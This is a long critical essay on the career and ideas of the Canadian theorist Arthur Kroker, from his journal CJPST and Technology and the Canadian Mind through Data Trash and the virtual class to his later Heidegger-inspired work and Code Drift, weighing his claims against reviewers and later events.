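# Arthur Kroker: the career and work of a Canadian theorist of technology, culture and the posthuman

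## From Winnipeg to Montreal: education, a journal and the first books, 1975 to 1991

Arthur Kroker (born 1945) is a Canadian political scientist who writes about how technology affects culture, politics and the human body. He has taught in Winnipeg, Montreal and Victoria, and for most of his career he edited journals and books with his wife, Marilouise Kroker. His readers come from political theory, media studies and the art world. In a radio profile, CBC (1995), the Canadian public broadcaster, suggested that he might be the country's most interesting thinker on culture and technology since the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Doughty (1999), in *The Interpretation of Technology*, also placed him alongside McLuhan and thought he was worth the effort of reading, though he found much of the prose almost impossible to parse.

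Much of Kroker's later work concerns the posthuman, a condition in which human beings can no longer be understood as separate from their technologies. Theorists disagree about whether that condition has arrived and whether anyone should welcome it. Transhumanism is a programme for improving or surpassing human beings by technical means, such as extending life or sharpening memory. Kroker is a critical posthumanist rather than a transhumanist. A transhumanist considering a memory implant asks whether it works and who can have it, while a critical posthumanist asks who controls the device and what becomes of the idea of a person once memory depends on it.

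### Winnipeg and the journal

Kroker grew up in Red Rock, a mill town in northern Ontario, and left at 17 for a seminary, intending to become a priest. He turned to political science instead and received his doctorate from McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1975. The encyclopedia.com entry *Kroker, Arthur (W.)* lists his later posts. He was an assistant professor at the University of Winnipeg from 1975, directed its Canadian studies programme in 1979 and 1980, and became an associate professor of political science in 1980. He moved to Concordia University in Montreal at the same rank in 1981 and became a full professor in 1987.

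In Winnipeg the Krokers founded the *Canadian Journal of Political and Social Theory* (CJPST). An early masthead lists Arthur as editor and Marilouise as assistant editor, with four McMaster political scientists among the advisers. *About the Journal*, a history on the site of CJPST's online successor, CTheory, gives the journal's dates as 1976 to 1991, but *Vol. 1 No. 1 (1977)* is dated 30 April 1977. Perhaps the editors count from the year they set the journal up.

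The stated aim of that first issue was to develop "a distinctively Canadian intellectual sensibility". Its contents were an odd mixture for a political science journal, starting with a poem by Marya Fiamengo. Ben Agger wrote on critical theory, the German tradition of Marxist social criticism. The poet Irving Layton wrote on the British socialist Harold Laski, and Kroker contributed an essay on moral economy. Later issues covered psychoanalysis, Hollywood, feminism and Mexican thought, and contributors came to include Jürgen Habermas, Herbert Marcuse, Susan Sontag and Jean Baudrillard.

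*The Warring Subject* (Kroker, 1981), written for the journal's fifth anniversary, described the contributors' shared attempt to reconcile the universal claims of theory with the particular demands of Canadian history. Kroker also explained the journal's move to Montreal. He wrote that being in Winnipeg had kept it from adopting a metropolitan attitude and had shown the importance of regional thought. Montreal, he argued, would place it between English Canada and Quebec, the two intellectual worlds at the centre of the national debate. He did not mention his new post at Concordia, which was presumably also a reason for the move.

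### *Technology and the Canadian Mind*

Kroker's first book was about reconciling theory with Canadian history. The Krokers issued it through their own press and had reprinted it twice by 1987. In *Technology and the Canadian Mind*, Kroker (1984) claimed that Canada's main contribution to North American thought is a sustained reflection on technology. He explains this mostly by location. Canadians live next to the United States and inside its economy, so they meet new techniques early and at full strength but do not direct them. They also keep enough of a European inheritance to notice what the new techniques displace, though they do not feel entirely at home in that inheritance either. And Canada relies on railway, telegraph, radio and television to hold itself together, although radio and television also bring in American culture. Kroker calls this reliance "technological nationalism" and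 finds its emblem in Toronto's CN Tower, which is a transmitter, a restaurant and an advertisement for the city's modernity.

Kroker also cites songs by the rock band Rush, Margaret Atwood's writing and Alex Colville's paintings as evidence. One could make a similar list for almost any industrial country, so his case depends mainly on the three thinkers who each get a chapter.

The philosopher George Grant stands for technological dependency. By "technique" he meant a will to master nature and other people, and he rejected the usual view of technology as a set of tools that people can pick up or put down. He wrote that "technique is ourselves", because he thought modern North Americans already understand freedom as the power to remake the world as they choose. That leaves them no separate standard by which to judge what they lose to technology. Grant also thought that the older ways of speaking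 about the good had broken up, which made a sense of loss hard to put into words, even privately. All that remained were "intimations of deprival", passing hints that something had gone missing, and he advised his readers to listen for them.

This dependency is unusual because it works from within, through a colony's own idea of freedom, which is harder to give up than a governor is to expel. Kroker finds two refusals in Grant's response, one historical and one philosophical. Grant spoke for the Loyalists, who had fled north from the American Revolution, and in *Lament for a Nation* (1965) he mourned the end of Canada as a sovereign state. He also rejected the picture of human beings as pure will on which, in his view, American liberalism depends. Kroker admires the diagnosis and calls Grant "the Nietzsche of the New World", after the German philosopher who had traced modern nihilism to an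 empty will to power. He thinks much less of Grant's politics, objecting that Grant's religious temperament leads to lament and contemplation and leaves no room for collective struggle.

McLuhan stands at the opposite pole, as a technological humanist. He held that every medium both extends and numbs a human faculty. He read the myth of Narcissus, who mistook his own reflection for another person, as a story about people who fail to recognise their own powers in their machines. His remedy was to study the effects of media as an artist would and then turn them to creative use. Aronowitz (1985), in *Technology and Culture*, reported Kroker's reservation that McLuhan largely overlooked corporate ownership of these extensions of people's senses.

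Kroker places Harold Innis between the two. Innis was an economic historian who explained Canada's development by its exports of raw materials, such as furs and cod, to richer countries, and who later wrote about communication and empire. Kroker calls his position technological realism, because Innis expected any technology to bring both domination and freedom. The best illustration is the Canadian Pacific Railway, which carried European civilisation across the prairies in technical form but also provoked a populist politics in the West against Ontario's business class. Innis wanted a balance between time, meaning memory and tradition, and space, meaning expansion and control over distance. Kroker calls him "the last and best of all the Canadian thinkers". Aronowitz reads this preference as political, because only Innis offered a way to build a democratic public that could argue about technology.

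Aronowitz was a sympathetic reviewer who published his review in Kroker's own journal and also endorsed the book. The most searching objection came from the social theorist Ian Angus, who had already criticised the book in a 1988 review essay. In *Orality in the twilight of humanism*, Angus (1993) agreed that Canadian thought has taken shape as a critique of technology but denied that Innis mediates between Grant and McLuhan. He saw Canada as a tension between extremes that cannot be reconciled, and in that sense as always having been "postmodern".

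Angus supports this objection with his reading of Innis. On this reading, Innis set the spoken word and the continuity of tradition against the mechanised control of space, yet he thought of space as already measured and quantified, which is how engineers and empires treat it. He could therefore ask for a counterweight to the imperial order but could not criticise its foundations. Angus concludes that Innis "reverses empire but cannot imagine an exit from it." If Angus is right, balance can only hold empire in check, which makes it a poor candidate for a synthesis.

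Kroker had already conceded part of this. He wrote that Innis only *wished* to create a lasting synthesis, that he died aware of the deadlock in his own project, and that his perspective is a wound in Canadian thought which will not close. This is much closer to Angus than the neat scheme of two poles and a middle term suggests. The objection still leaves room for a weaker claim, that Innis kept domination and emancipation in view at the same time. That is enough to make him useful, but it hardly makes him the resolution of the other two.

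Other readers have complained that the three labels are too tidy. A University of Guelph dissertation, *Some Ethical and Public Policy Implications of Technological Dependency* (1999), argues that Innis, McLuhan and Grant share more than Kroker allows, and that all three were more critical of technology than he acknowledges. Angus, by contrast, thinks the extremes lie further apart than Kroker does. *Arthur Kroker's Canadian Discourse*, an essay on the teaching site media-studies.ca, sensibly treats the scheme as a working hypothesis that students may later drop.

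### Baudrillard and *The Postmodern Scene*

Aronowitz had also warned that post-structuralism, the French movement that treats meaning as an effect of shifting relations among signs, seemed all too compatible with technological society. In his view, if nothing has substance, nothing stands in the way of power. Kroker was by then moving towards French theory himself. Doughty noticed the change from the cover of the Winter 1984 issue of CJPST, which was shocking pink instead of the usual dull orange and carried "before" and "after" pictures of Elvis Presley, the caption "Cynical Commodity" and a line from Baudrillard.

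Baudrillard, a French sociologist, is the main source for what came next, and his central idea is simulation. He thought that in consumer societies, models, brands and television images come first and people arrange things to match them, whereas images are ordinarily assumed to copy things that already exist. There is then no longer an independent original to check the image against. His best-known example is Disneyland. He argued that the park is so obviously make-believe that it helps persuade visitors that the America outside the gates is real, when that America is also organized around images.

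*The Postmodern Scene* (Kroker and Cook, 1986) applied this to art, money, sex and politics. David Cook, a political theorist at the University of Toronto, wrote with Kroker again decades later. They use "postmodern" to mean a culture that has lost its confidence in truth, progress and the stable self and carries on at greater speed without them. They take the thesis of the "death of the social" from Baudrillard, who put forward three versions of it. In the first, society never existed as a real bond between people, only as a simulation of one. In the second, it exists as a residue, a growing apparatus for managing whatever and whoever is left over. In the third, which is the easiest to defend, society was real for a time, while work, power and contracts gave people a shared space, and it is now dissolving into networks in which individuals serve as terminals for information.

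Kroker and Cook's most definite argument builds on the German sociologist Claus Offe. He had argued that goods and labour tend to drop out of market exchange under advanced capitalism, and that the state must keep putting them back without seeming to interfere with private business. Kroker and Cook argued that art, in a wide sense that includes fashion, advertising, rock video and architecture, does much of this. It keeps renewing the desire to buy, and so keeps commodities in circulation after usefulness is no longer much of a reason to want them. They call this "estheticized recommodification". They illustrate the claim but do not test it, as they could have by asking, for instance, which industries depend most on design and publicity. Other claims are looser still. They date the postmodern scene from Augustine in the fourth century, which makes the word "postmodern" too broad to mark a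 period.

Kroker continued to use the Canadian material. Grant had described the American space programme as producing beings "half-flesh, half-metal", and Kroker quoted the phrase in 1984. The preface to the second edition of *The Postmodern Scene*, in 1987, returns to the image and presents human beings who are "part-metal and part-flesh" as a product of current technology. This is an early form of the posthuman in Kroker's work, and it owes at least as much to Grant, a conservative philosopher in Halifax, as to French theory.

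The balance that Kroker had valued in Innis did vanish. To readers who found the book too pessimistic, he and Cook replied that extreme pessimism is the only realistic basis for political action, because it breaks with liberal compromises that only save appearances and because it pushes the culture's own tendencies, on the page, until they collapse. The first reason is at least understandable as politics. The second assumes that describing a process in a heated enough style changes the process, and they give no example of this happening. Aronowitz's warning still applies to the book.

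### Panic

The same preface calls *The Postmodern Scene* "a panic book". Two years later, Kroker, Kroker and Cook (1989) published *Panic Encyclopedia*, an alphabetical collection of short entries from Panic Art to Panic Zombies, with contributions from artists and writers including Baudrillard. Panic is their name for the mood of late twentieth-century culture, in which exhilaration and dread occur together. They point out that the word's meaning has reversed. In antiquity the appearance of the god Pan meant a sudden calm, a pause between frenzy and reflection, but now there is no pause. They attribute the mood to the loss of agreed standards for public conduct outside the self and of a firm foundation within it. A reviewer in the magazine Mediamatic illustrated the idea by imagining the ideal reader, who watches genocide and a bank crisis on the late news, sincerely wonders what the world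 is coming to, and then cheers up with a drink and some channel-hopping.

The entry "Panic Suburbs" shows the method at its best. It starts with the lawn, which once only the English aristocracy could afford and which every suburban household must now keep up. Kroker and colleagues read the lawn as a display of private property, leisure and exclusivity. They add that its owner has sprayed it with chemicals to keep animal life away, so it is both pleasant and menacing. They also say that suburban politics has shrunk to roads, sewers, schools and the defence of property lines, and that television thrives on the resulting boredom.

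The *Atlantic Monthly* had reported that American developers were building new "nineteenth-century towns" for people who wanted to leave both the city and the ordinary suburb. These were copies of towns that had never existed. They are simulations that rich buyers can live in, since the image of the old town came first and the builders supplied streets to match. There is dread in them too, because their charm depends on intense policing and on a ruined city somewhere else. The older suburbs, with their malls and jobs, become the working city. In Detroit, meanwhile, politicians were discussing whether to turn the deserted centre into farmland, with homesteads for unemployed workers who had originally left the South for the car factories.

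This is a sharp interpretation that needs very little of the surrounding vocabulary, but it is thin as sociology. The authors rely on a magazine report and a planner's remark about what sells, quote no residents of such a town, and simply assert that suburbs have almost abolished political resistance.

CBC later took a sentence from this entry as an example of Kroker's unreadability. In it, the "lawn care specialist and the beautician" fuse to create the unconsciousness of suburban life. In context, this roughly means that suburbanites groom their grass as they groom their faces, and mistake the look of a life for the life itself. CBC's reporter called such writing "bafflegab" and blamed it for keeping Kroker off the best-seller lists, but thought there was something important underneath. Kroker and Cook had already defended the style, saying they wrote at "hyper-speed" so that a reader would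 experience the mood as well as learn about it. This defence works well enough for the comic entries, but less well for claims about how an economy or a political system works, because a reader caught up in the mood has no way to tell whether they are true.

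## The internet years: CTheory and the theory of the virtual class, 1991 to 2002

### From print to e-mail

The Krokers printed the last issue of CJPST in 1991, its fifteenth year, and later explained why they stopped to Broken Pencil, a Canadian magazine about small publications. As Winkler reported in *See the Theory*, postage and paper had become more expensive, and the new federal sales tax raised the price for readers. The delay between issues bothered them more than the cost. CJPST came out twice a year, and Marilouise Kroker wanted to referee, revise and publish an article within about a month. Online, she said, they could discuss a French election the following week, or the next day if they had to. Arthur Kroker added that Canadian granting agencies were pushing all their journals online purely to save money.

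The new journal, CTheory, started as an e-mail list and later added a website. A San José State University catalogue entry, *CTHEORY /Canadian Journal of Political and Social Theory*, dates its first issue to September 1993. Subscribers received new articles by e-mail each week, before the site published them. In 1996 Winkler put the site's traffic at a million hits a year. A hit is a request for a single file, so the number of readers was much smaller. A 1997 McMaster alumni article, reproduced in media-studies.ca's *Arthur and Marilouise Kroker*, gives the readership as 3,500 people in more than 100 countries. The editorial board included Baudrillard, the novelist Kathy Acker and the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling.

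The Krokers began to prefer short essays because few people would read a very long one on a screen. Their web editor, Carl Steadman, set the essays in black on white with almost no pictures. It is unclear how far CTheory remained an ordinary scholarly journal. Winkler calls it refereed, while the SJSU entry lists it as not peer reviewed. Perhaps referees read the essays but not the quick responses to events, which probably could not have waited for review. CTheory had one paid worker, who managed the e-mail list, and in 1996 Concordia wanted to cut the job. Marilouise Kroker complained that she had nothing printed to show administrators who were not online.

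### The partnership

Arthur Kroker drew a professor's salary, while Marilouise Kroker's job was general editor of CultureTexts, a book series the couple produced in Montreal and St. Martin's Press published in the United States. The books list both as general editors. According to the alumni article on media-studies.ca, she initiated two of the feminist anthologies they edited together, *The Hysterical Male* and *The Last Sex*, and co-wrote or co-edited nearly all their projects. In the Broken Pencil interview, she talks about refereeing, schedules and staff, and he talks about Canada and the funding agencies. This suggests a rough division of labour, though one interview is limited evidence. Their ideas are also hard to separate. In Rhizome's 1997 *e-terview with CTHEORY*, they answered as "we" and said that electronic art always has collective authors.

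The Krokers also performed together. CBC followed them to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where about 150 people had come expecting an art lecture with slides. Instead the Krokers, both dressed in black, performed stories with titles such as "Shopping for Jesus". In another piece, they take Nietzsche shopping at the Gap, the clothing chain, to see how far they can get before a clerk says hello. Arthur Kroker said the shop's smooth, unbroken rows of beige and navy made it a good metaphor for the end of the century. *Artists Statement*, a programme note in the ISEA Archives, describes an electronic cabaret they staged with the composer Steve Gibson. They also taught together, giving courses and lectures in sociology at Boston College in 2000 and 2001, as Wood notes in *Viral Power* (2004).

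### Sampling the past

*The Possessed Individual* reverses "possessive individualism", the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson's phrase for the liberal idea that people own themselves and their abilities. Kroker thought that technology now owned the individual. In a review, the Dutch media critic Geert Lovink (1992) wrote that the possessed individual is possessed by virtual reality. Kroker built his case from French writers, taking the idea of technology as speed from Paul Virilio, as simulation from Baudrillard, and as a way of forming the self from Michel Foucault. He recommended reading them to understand the United States. Cragg (1992), also reviewing the book, admired its account of the debates among these writers but wanted more examples from ordinary life, which Cragg thought would have helped Kroker explain how power works in America.

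*Spasm*, published a year later with a CD by Gibson, has a better example. Suppose a producer takes two seconds of drumming from an old soul record. A sampler stores the sound as a string of numbers, and the producer can then repeat it, slow it down and lay it under a preacher's voice from another decade. The drummer, the session and the year have dropped away. Kroker (1993), in *Spasm*, argued that digital culture handles people in the same way, and he matched the sampler's commands to the treatment they receive:

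- Looping repeats a sound. The media likewise repeat styles of face, body and personality until people take them on.
- Filtering lets only part of a sound through. An action now makes sense only by reference to images that people already know.
- Panning moves a sound between speakers. The media track a person's likes and dislikes from several directions at once.

Doughty gives the clearest account of what this does to history. Human memory is selective too, but people arrange what they remember into ordered stories, and they can argue about rival versions and sometimes roughly agree. Stored data has no such order. Anyone can pull out fragments and recombine them, so people lose the shared sequence they used to argue over.

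The analogy works better for music than for history. Listeners often recognise a sample and look for the original, and people can use a searchable newspaper archive to expose a false story as easily as to find one. Much depends on whether the fragment keeps its date and source. Kroker partly allows for this, since he also treats sampling as a way for artists to work out the media's codes and break them.

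Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was worth the effort. Fogel, in *Brief Reviews*, called it "megalo(spas)manic". Pinter, in the scholarly review *Spasm*, conceded that the book might seem inarticulate but thought it changed the language available for thinking about technology. Cragg (1993), in *Spasm*, asked whether a few experimental artists could represent a whole culture, and noted that Kroker never dealt with technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society on a course people cannot alter. In an affectionate preface, Sterling wondered whether the book was political theory reduced to the rambling condition of science fiction.

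### The will to virtuality and the recline of the West

Kroker wrote *Data Trash*, his best-known book of the decade, with Michael Weinstein, a political philosopher in Chicago who also wrote rap poetry and photography criticism. They worked over the internet and had not met in person for five years. The book sold more than 20,000 copies, mostly in the United States.

The theory rests on a claim about desire for what Kroker and Weinstein (1994), in *Data Trash*, call the will to virtuality, which is the will to surrender oneself to environments that technology produces. They illustrate it with a remark quoted by the German critic Walter Benjamin, that film-makers were treating the actor as a stage prop to be inserted at the proper place; someone with the will to virtuality wants to be that prop. They find beneath this will a mostly unconscious wish for something to replace human beings altogether.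 They therefore call people of the present "post-human, but not yet unhuman", living in an interval before extinction or replacement.

Kroker and Weinstein's evidence for the wish consists of films, news items, philosophers and remarks overheard at conferences. People usually give more ordinary reasons for going online, such as looking something up or talking to friends. Kroker and Weinstein regard these reasons as covers for the wish, which makes it nearly impossible to say what would count against their claim.

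"Recline" is a pun on *The Decline of the West*, the German historian Oswald Spengler's book about the ageing of civilisations. In a reclining culture, people lie back and let devices do more and more for them. They grow weaker from disuse and so need more devices. Kroker and Weinstein compare this culture to a hospice equipped with virtual-reality programs, and expect outbreaks of fascism to interrupt its comfort. Kroker told Lovink that *The Simpsons* was the best portrait of the recliner.

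Here Kroker departs from Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who had described modern technology as a restless demand that turns everything, including people, into a stock of resources on call. "Heidegger was wrong," Kroker had written in *Spasm*. He sees the restlessness as a veneer over inertia and exhaustion, a "great shutting-down of experience". A viewer flicking through hundreds of channels from the sofa would fit this description. The break is only partial, because Kroker and Weinstein still use Heidegger's term for the stock, "standing reserve".

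### The virtual class

The virtual class is the group that profits from moving life and work onto digital networks and promotes the move. Kroker and Weinstein describe the whole communications industry as its economic base and divide its members into three groups. Most of the owners are cynical business people who want to win a market. A few are visionaries who sincerely believe that computers will set people free, and the cynics use their enthusiasm as advertising. The engineers, scientists and game developers may or may not share this belief, but they depend on the same expansion for their living. Members of the class compete ruthlessly but agree that everyone must go online. They also have the government's help. Kroker and Weinstein write that the class "has its administration in the White House", where the Clinton administration was promoting an "information highway".

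Kroker and Weinstein contrast this highway with the internet as it already existed. Amsterdam had an online Digital City, environmentalists were building networks and novelists were experimenting with hypertext. In their account, the virtual class wants the traffic without this public life. Following Marx, they hold that any technology creates possibilities for both emancipation and domination, a view that restores some of the balance Kroker had admired in Innis.

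The highway attracts people with a promise of power. It offers them any information at any time, then contact with others who share their interests, and eventually programs that choose well on their behalf. To choose well, the programs must monitor and test their users. *Data Trash* describes the result in a sentence that also appears in *Global Algorithm 1.4*, an excerpt published by CTheory: "you will pay for information with information". The network collects facts about its users and returns them as a tailored selection, so what feels like control also keeps each user in place.

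Kroker described the virtual class's political strategy in two stages. During "facilitation", companies and governments encourage everyone to join the network. During "consolidation", once people depend on it, business closes down its free public uses. The virtual class gains customers, control of intellectual property and a larger share of public money. Industrial workers face welfare cuts, low-level service jobs or retraining, Kroker told Lovink. He also spoke to CBC of "surplus countries" in Africa and Asia that the technological economy no longer needed.

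Kroker and Weinstein apply this argument to Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft. The journalist John Seabrook had worried in the *New Yorker* that whoever supplied the highway's operating system would have great influence over how people communicate. They reply that the supplier gains no power in the conventional sense, because operating systems only let people in. In their view, Gates's real power lies in making entry easy, and they compare him to Charon, the ferryman of the dead, rather than to Zeus.

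They respond to the virtual class by imagining a "hyper-texted body" rather than by telling people to log off. The term means roughly a user who takes to the technology so completely that it no longer serves its owners. They compare this user to the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871, but never describe what such a user would do day to day.

### Critics and defenders

Publishers Weekly's review of *Data Trash* (1994) complained that the book covered too many topics with too little evidence, so that it resembled a conspiracy theory, and that it recommended no action. The complaint about evidence is fair. In *Data Trash* (Lovink, 1996), an interview named after the book, Kroker supports his picture of the virtual class with two remarks from Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. A guide there had said "We just want to do good for the human race", which Kroker took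 as missionary zeal. A designer had asked who needed all this junk, which Kroker took as a sign of deep fractures within the class. His theory can explain both enthusiasm and doubt, so neither remark tests it.

Cragg (1994) found the scenario in *Data Trash* "grim but coherent" but thought the book presented it deterministically. Kroker rejected determinism in his interviews, and told CBC that "there are no inevitabilities in human history". The book is harder to read as a rejection of determinism, because although its political chapters describe a struggle that either side could win, the chapter on recline suggests that people have already given in without knowing it.

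Reviewers made the usual complaints about the prose. Gillespie, who reviewed the book for the art and technology organisation Leonardo, took nearly three months to read it, two pages at a sitting. He concluded that it repeated McLuhan's warning about extensions of the body, and that McLuhan wrote much better. The charge of repetition is unfair to the book's political argument, which is about ownership, a subject Kroker had accused McLuhan of neglecting.

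Lovink thought Kroker had at last found his topic after years of overcomplicated writing, and that critics were angry because he had named an opponent so clearly. Doughty accepted the philosopher Mark Kingwell's joke that many of Kroker's fans like the books without knowing what they mean, but he drew from them a practical programme more definite than anything in *Data Trash*. He thought governments that consult citizens online should guarantee everyone access and stop established interests from controlling the discussion. He also expected calls for a bill of information rights, with privacy for individuals and disclosure for institutions.

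### *Hacking the Future*

The Krokers' next book, *Hacking the Future* (Kroker and Kroker, 1996), came with a CD on which they read its short stories and poems over electronic music. The book begins with a picture of a pregnant metal robot carrying a human foetus in a bubble outside her body. The Krokers first read the picture as a forecast that machines will take over even human fertility. They then suggest that the robot does not exist and is only a projection of two present anxieties: that the species is vanishing into machines, and that people already feel estranged from their own bodies. This second reading is more careful than most in *Data Trash*, because it treats the machine as evidence about the people who imagine it.

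In another story they visit Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and meet a couple in dirty wedding clothes beside a self-driving army vehicle. They report that the vehicle had driven itself about 200 miles from Erie to Pittsburgh one winter night with nobody aboard. They call this a "fabled tale", which is apt because the cities are only about 130 miles apart. In their view, the wedding dress and artificial intelligence are both clean, closed systems that become livelier on contact with dirt and traffic, an effect they call "artificial perversity". The story is whimsical, but it makes the sensible engineering point that a machine that works in a laboratory still has to cope with the disorder of a road.

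The most serious piece links two events of July 1995. Microsoft finished Windows 95 in the same week that Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, a United Nations safe area, and began to massacre its Muslim men and boys. Kroker and Kroker divide the world into "virtual flesh", the people the digital economy values, and "surplus flesh", the people it can ignore. Doughty quotes the passage at length with approval. It is a powerful rebuke to Western inattention, but the Krokers also say that the killers could act because technology had already made their victims surplus. They offer no evidence for this, and they leave out the nationalist war for territory that Bosnian Serb leaders were fighting.

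### The thesis and the later internet

Much of the online world described in *Data Trash* did arrive. Kroker and Weinstein expected profiles that would match people by interests and sexual preferences, and selectors that would offer them things they had not known they wanted. Gates and other promoters were promising much the same in 1994, so these predictions were not unusual. But *Data Trash* also described, ten years before Facebook existed, how people would give up information about themselves in exchange for such services. Google and Facebook later built enormous businesses on records of what people search for, read and click, and most of their users pay no money.

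They were wrong about where the money would come from. One of their theses is that advertising "must fail" because the electronic body has already escaped it, but advertising became the main source of income for both companies. Kroker also told CBC that business would turn internet users into passive consumers, as it had with earlier media. Social networks, however, depended on users who would post, film, rate and argue for free. This fits the idea that users give information instead of money, but not the prediction that they would become passive.

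Kroker and Weinstein were wrong that the virtual class had to destroy the open internet in order to survive. Companies built on top of it instead. Wikipedia remains free and carries no advertising, and large firms run their own servers on Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy. Seabrook had the stronger argument about Gates, whose control of the entrance was a quite conventional kind of power. In 2001 an American appeals court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by obstructing a rival web browser.

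The forecast about work is harder to assess. American unemployment fell to about 4 per cent in 2000, so the country did not seem to be running out of uses for labour. But the shift from factory jobs to poorly paid service work is closer to what Kroker told Lovink.

The weakest part of the theory is its concept of the virtual class. Kroker and Weinstein put media conglomerates and computer companies together because both wanted everyone online. Once everyone was online, the companies' interests diverged. In 2012 film and music companies backed the Stop Online Piracy Act, a tough American copyright bill, while Google campaigned against it and Wikipedia closed its English site for a day in protest. Congress dropped the bill. Kroker and Weinstein had allowed for rivalry over profits within the virtual class, but not for an open fight over the rules of the network.

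## The Victoria years: a research chair and the theory of the posthuman, 2003 to 2014

### A research chair and a centre

At Concordia, the Krokers had been defending CTheory's only paid job. In 2003 Arthur Kroker moved to the University of Victoria as professor of political science and Canada Research Chair in Technology, Culture and Theory. The federal government created these chairs in 2000 to help universities attract and keep prominent scholars, and funds each for five or seven years at a time. Kroker still held the title in January 2014, so his chair must have come up for renewal at least once.

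Kroker used the chair to create and direct the Pacific Centre for Technology and Culture (PACTAC). In their opening announcement, which a forum user reposted (elektro80, 2004), the Krokers promised research and teaching on how technological change affects culture, politics and society, with methods that would be "creative, experimental and immersive". The university, the Canada Foundation for Innovation and a provincial fund paid for the infrastructure. Marilouise Kroker became a senior research scholar at the university, according to Garrett's (2015) review of *Body Drift*.

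In the centre's first lecture series, in the winter of 2004, the New York musician DJ Spooky spoke about sound and remixing, and William Leiss, a past president of the Royal Society of Canada, spoke about the politics of genetics. Four other speakers discussed the war on terror. Kroker then launched a book of his own. CTheory streamed and archived the series, according to the Electronic Literature Organization's *PACTAC* (2004). The centre also ran an annual research seminar, and the University of Victoria's *Dr. Arthur Kroker* lists engineering, law, fine arts and Indigenous governance among the faculties it brought together.

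The Krokers also returned to print. In 2004, Arthur Kroker began editing the Digital Futures series for the University of Toronto Press. The press later published the Krokers' reader *Critical Digital Studies* (Kroker and Kroker, 2008), which collected work on blogs, podcasts, online role-playing games and sites such as MySpace. They had given up their printed journal because it was too slow, and a textbook on this subject has the same problem. By the second edition, in 2013, most of MySpace's users had left, and the Krokers added essays on social networks.

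### The will to technology

*The Will to Technology and the Culture of Nihilism* (2004), which Kroker launched at PACTAC, reversed one of his firmest opinions. He had written in *Spasm* that Heidegger was wrong, but in *Hyper-Heidegger*, an essay published in CTheory in October 2002, he called Heidegger "the theorist par excellence of the digital future". ABC BookWorld (2008) quotes the same line from the 2004 book.

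Heidegger traced machines to an older habit, which he called "enframing", of treating whatever exists as something to put in order and use. He therefore thought that nobody could understand technology by studying machines. Under enframing, a river becomes a source of megawatts, and employees become human resources. Once everything is treated this way, the will can aim only at its own increase, a condition Heidegger called the "will to will". Kroker uses "nihilism" here to mean that people keep striving at full power after their purposes are gone. The usual mood of nihilism is boredom, a sense that there is nothing in the world a person has to care about.

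In *Spasm*, Kroker had faulted Heidegger for missing the exhaustion beneath the restlessness. He now relied heavily on lectures that Heidegger gave in 1929 and 1930. Their long discussion of boredom probably explains why Kroker changed his mind. The English translation came out in 1995, two years after *Spasm*, so he may simply have discovered that Heidegger had made the same point before him.

He also adopted Heidegger's idea that technology is both a danger and a "saving power". In this view, people cannot refuse technology, because it has already shaped what they are, but they may find another way of living with it by thinking it through to its origins. Both men expected art to help. Morimura, a Japanese scholar, later used Kroker's book to question Heidegger's confidence on this point.

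Kroker argues that Heidegger's Nazism makes him a guide to a coming "virtual fascism", and that Heidegger broke with the party because it was not metaphysical enough for him. This overstates the break, since Heidegger resigned as rector of Freiburg University in 1934 but remained a party member until 1945. Even if Kroker is right about Heidegger's motives, his complicity with Nazism is no evidence that he understood a different kind of fascism.

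Kroker takes his idea of the drive from Nietzsche, who argued that people whose highest values have collapsed do not stop willing, because they would rather will nothingness than not will at all. In an interview with the bookseller Peter Maravelis, *BODY DRIFT in the Writings of Judith Butler, Katherine Hayles, and Donna Haraway*, Kroker said that the will to power anticipated the present fetish for "Big Data" and augmented bodies. A good example would be a company that collects every fact it can about its customers before it knows what the facts are for. Kroker admires Heidegger for not sharing Nietzsche's hope that people could still create new values.

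Kroker takes his economics from Marx, who distinguished the merchant, who turns money into goods and the goods into more money, from the lender, whose money seems to grow by itself. Kroker thinks the whole economy is moving towards the lender's position, where circulation is the purpose of business and goods are incidental. In *Marx as a Dark Futurist*, an extract from the book, he makes two opposite forecasts, which together cover almost anything an economy could do. Virtual capitalism may need no production or consumption, only exchanges at enormous speed. Or "just the reverse" may happen, with an explosion of production, a feast of consumption, and violent swings between excess and recession.

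Marx describes the process as it appears in the economy, Nietzsche describes the drive behind it, and Heidegger describes the resulting world, in which people and things alike are held ready for use. In *The Will to Technology and the Culture of Nihilism*, Kroker (2004) concludes that a "will to technology" runs through every part of contemporary culture, society and politics, and that capitalism is only its current name.

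This reverses the explanation, or at least discards a better one. Marx argued that capitalists keep buying new machines because rivals will undersell any firm that does not, and one can check that account against particular industries. Kroker replaces it with a will that belongs to nobody. In *Data Trash* he and Weinstein had at least named a group of people, the virtual class. The 2004 book also has material on digital sweatshops, which fits the earlier theory better because sweatshops have owners.

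Philosophers did take notice of the book. Groth (2005) reviewed *The Will to Technology and the Culture of Nihilism* in *The Review of Metaphysics*.

### Code drift

By 2010 the Krokers were more interested in change that has no direction, which they called drift, than in a will that pushes in one direction. They used the word for unplanned change in bodies, codes, archives and history as these pass through digital technology. They developed the idea at two PACTAC workshops, in June 2009 and March 2010, with a federal research grant. The Australian performance artist Stelarc gave a lecture there called "The Comatose, the Cadaver, and the Chimera", and the artist Jackson 2Bears contributed an essay about a conversation with spirits inside a simulated Coast Salish longhouse.

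In *Code Drift*, the collection that came out of the workshops, Kroker and Kroker (2010) modelled the idea of code drift on genetic drift, a chance change in how common a gene is. If a storm kills half the beetles on an island and most of the survivors happen to be green, the next generation will be greener, even though being green was no help in the storm. The Krokers argue, and say they mean it literally, that digital technology changes in the same way, through unexpected uses that nobody can program in advance.

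Their main example is a loudspeaker that sends out a beam of ultrasound, which people can hear only when they step into it. A television network installed one at a billboard on a busy Manhattan street to advertise a series about the paranormal. Passers-by heard a voice whisper "Who's there?" When New Yorkers learned about it, they went there to hear it.

The Krokers analyze this device with McLuhan's "tetrad", the four effects he attributed to every new medium. In their account, it makes the ordinary ear obsolete, because that ear lets in every nearby noise. It introduces sound meant for one listener and brings back the intimacy of a whisper. If people take it far enough, it reverses into silence, with each passenger on a crowded subway train sealed in a private cocoon. The description fits a subway train well, although headphones had already caused most of this isolation.

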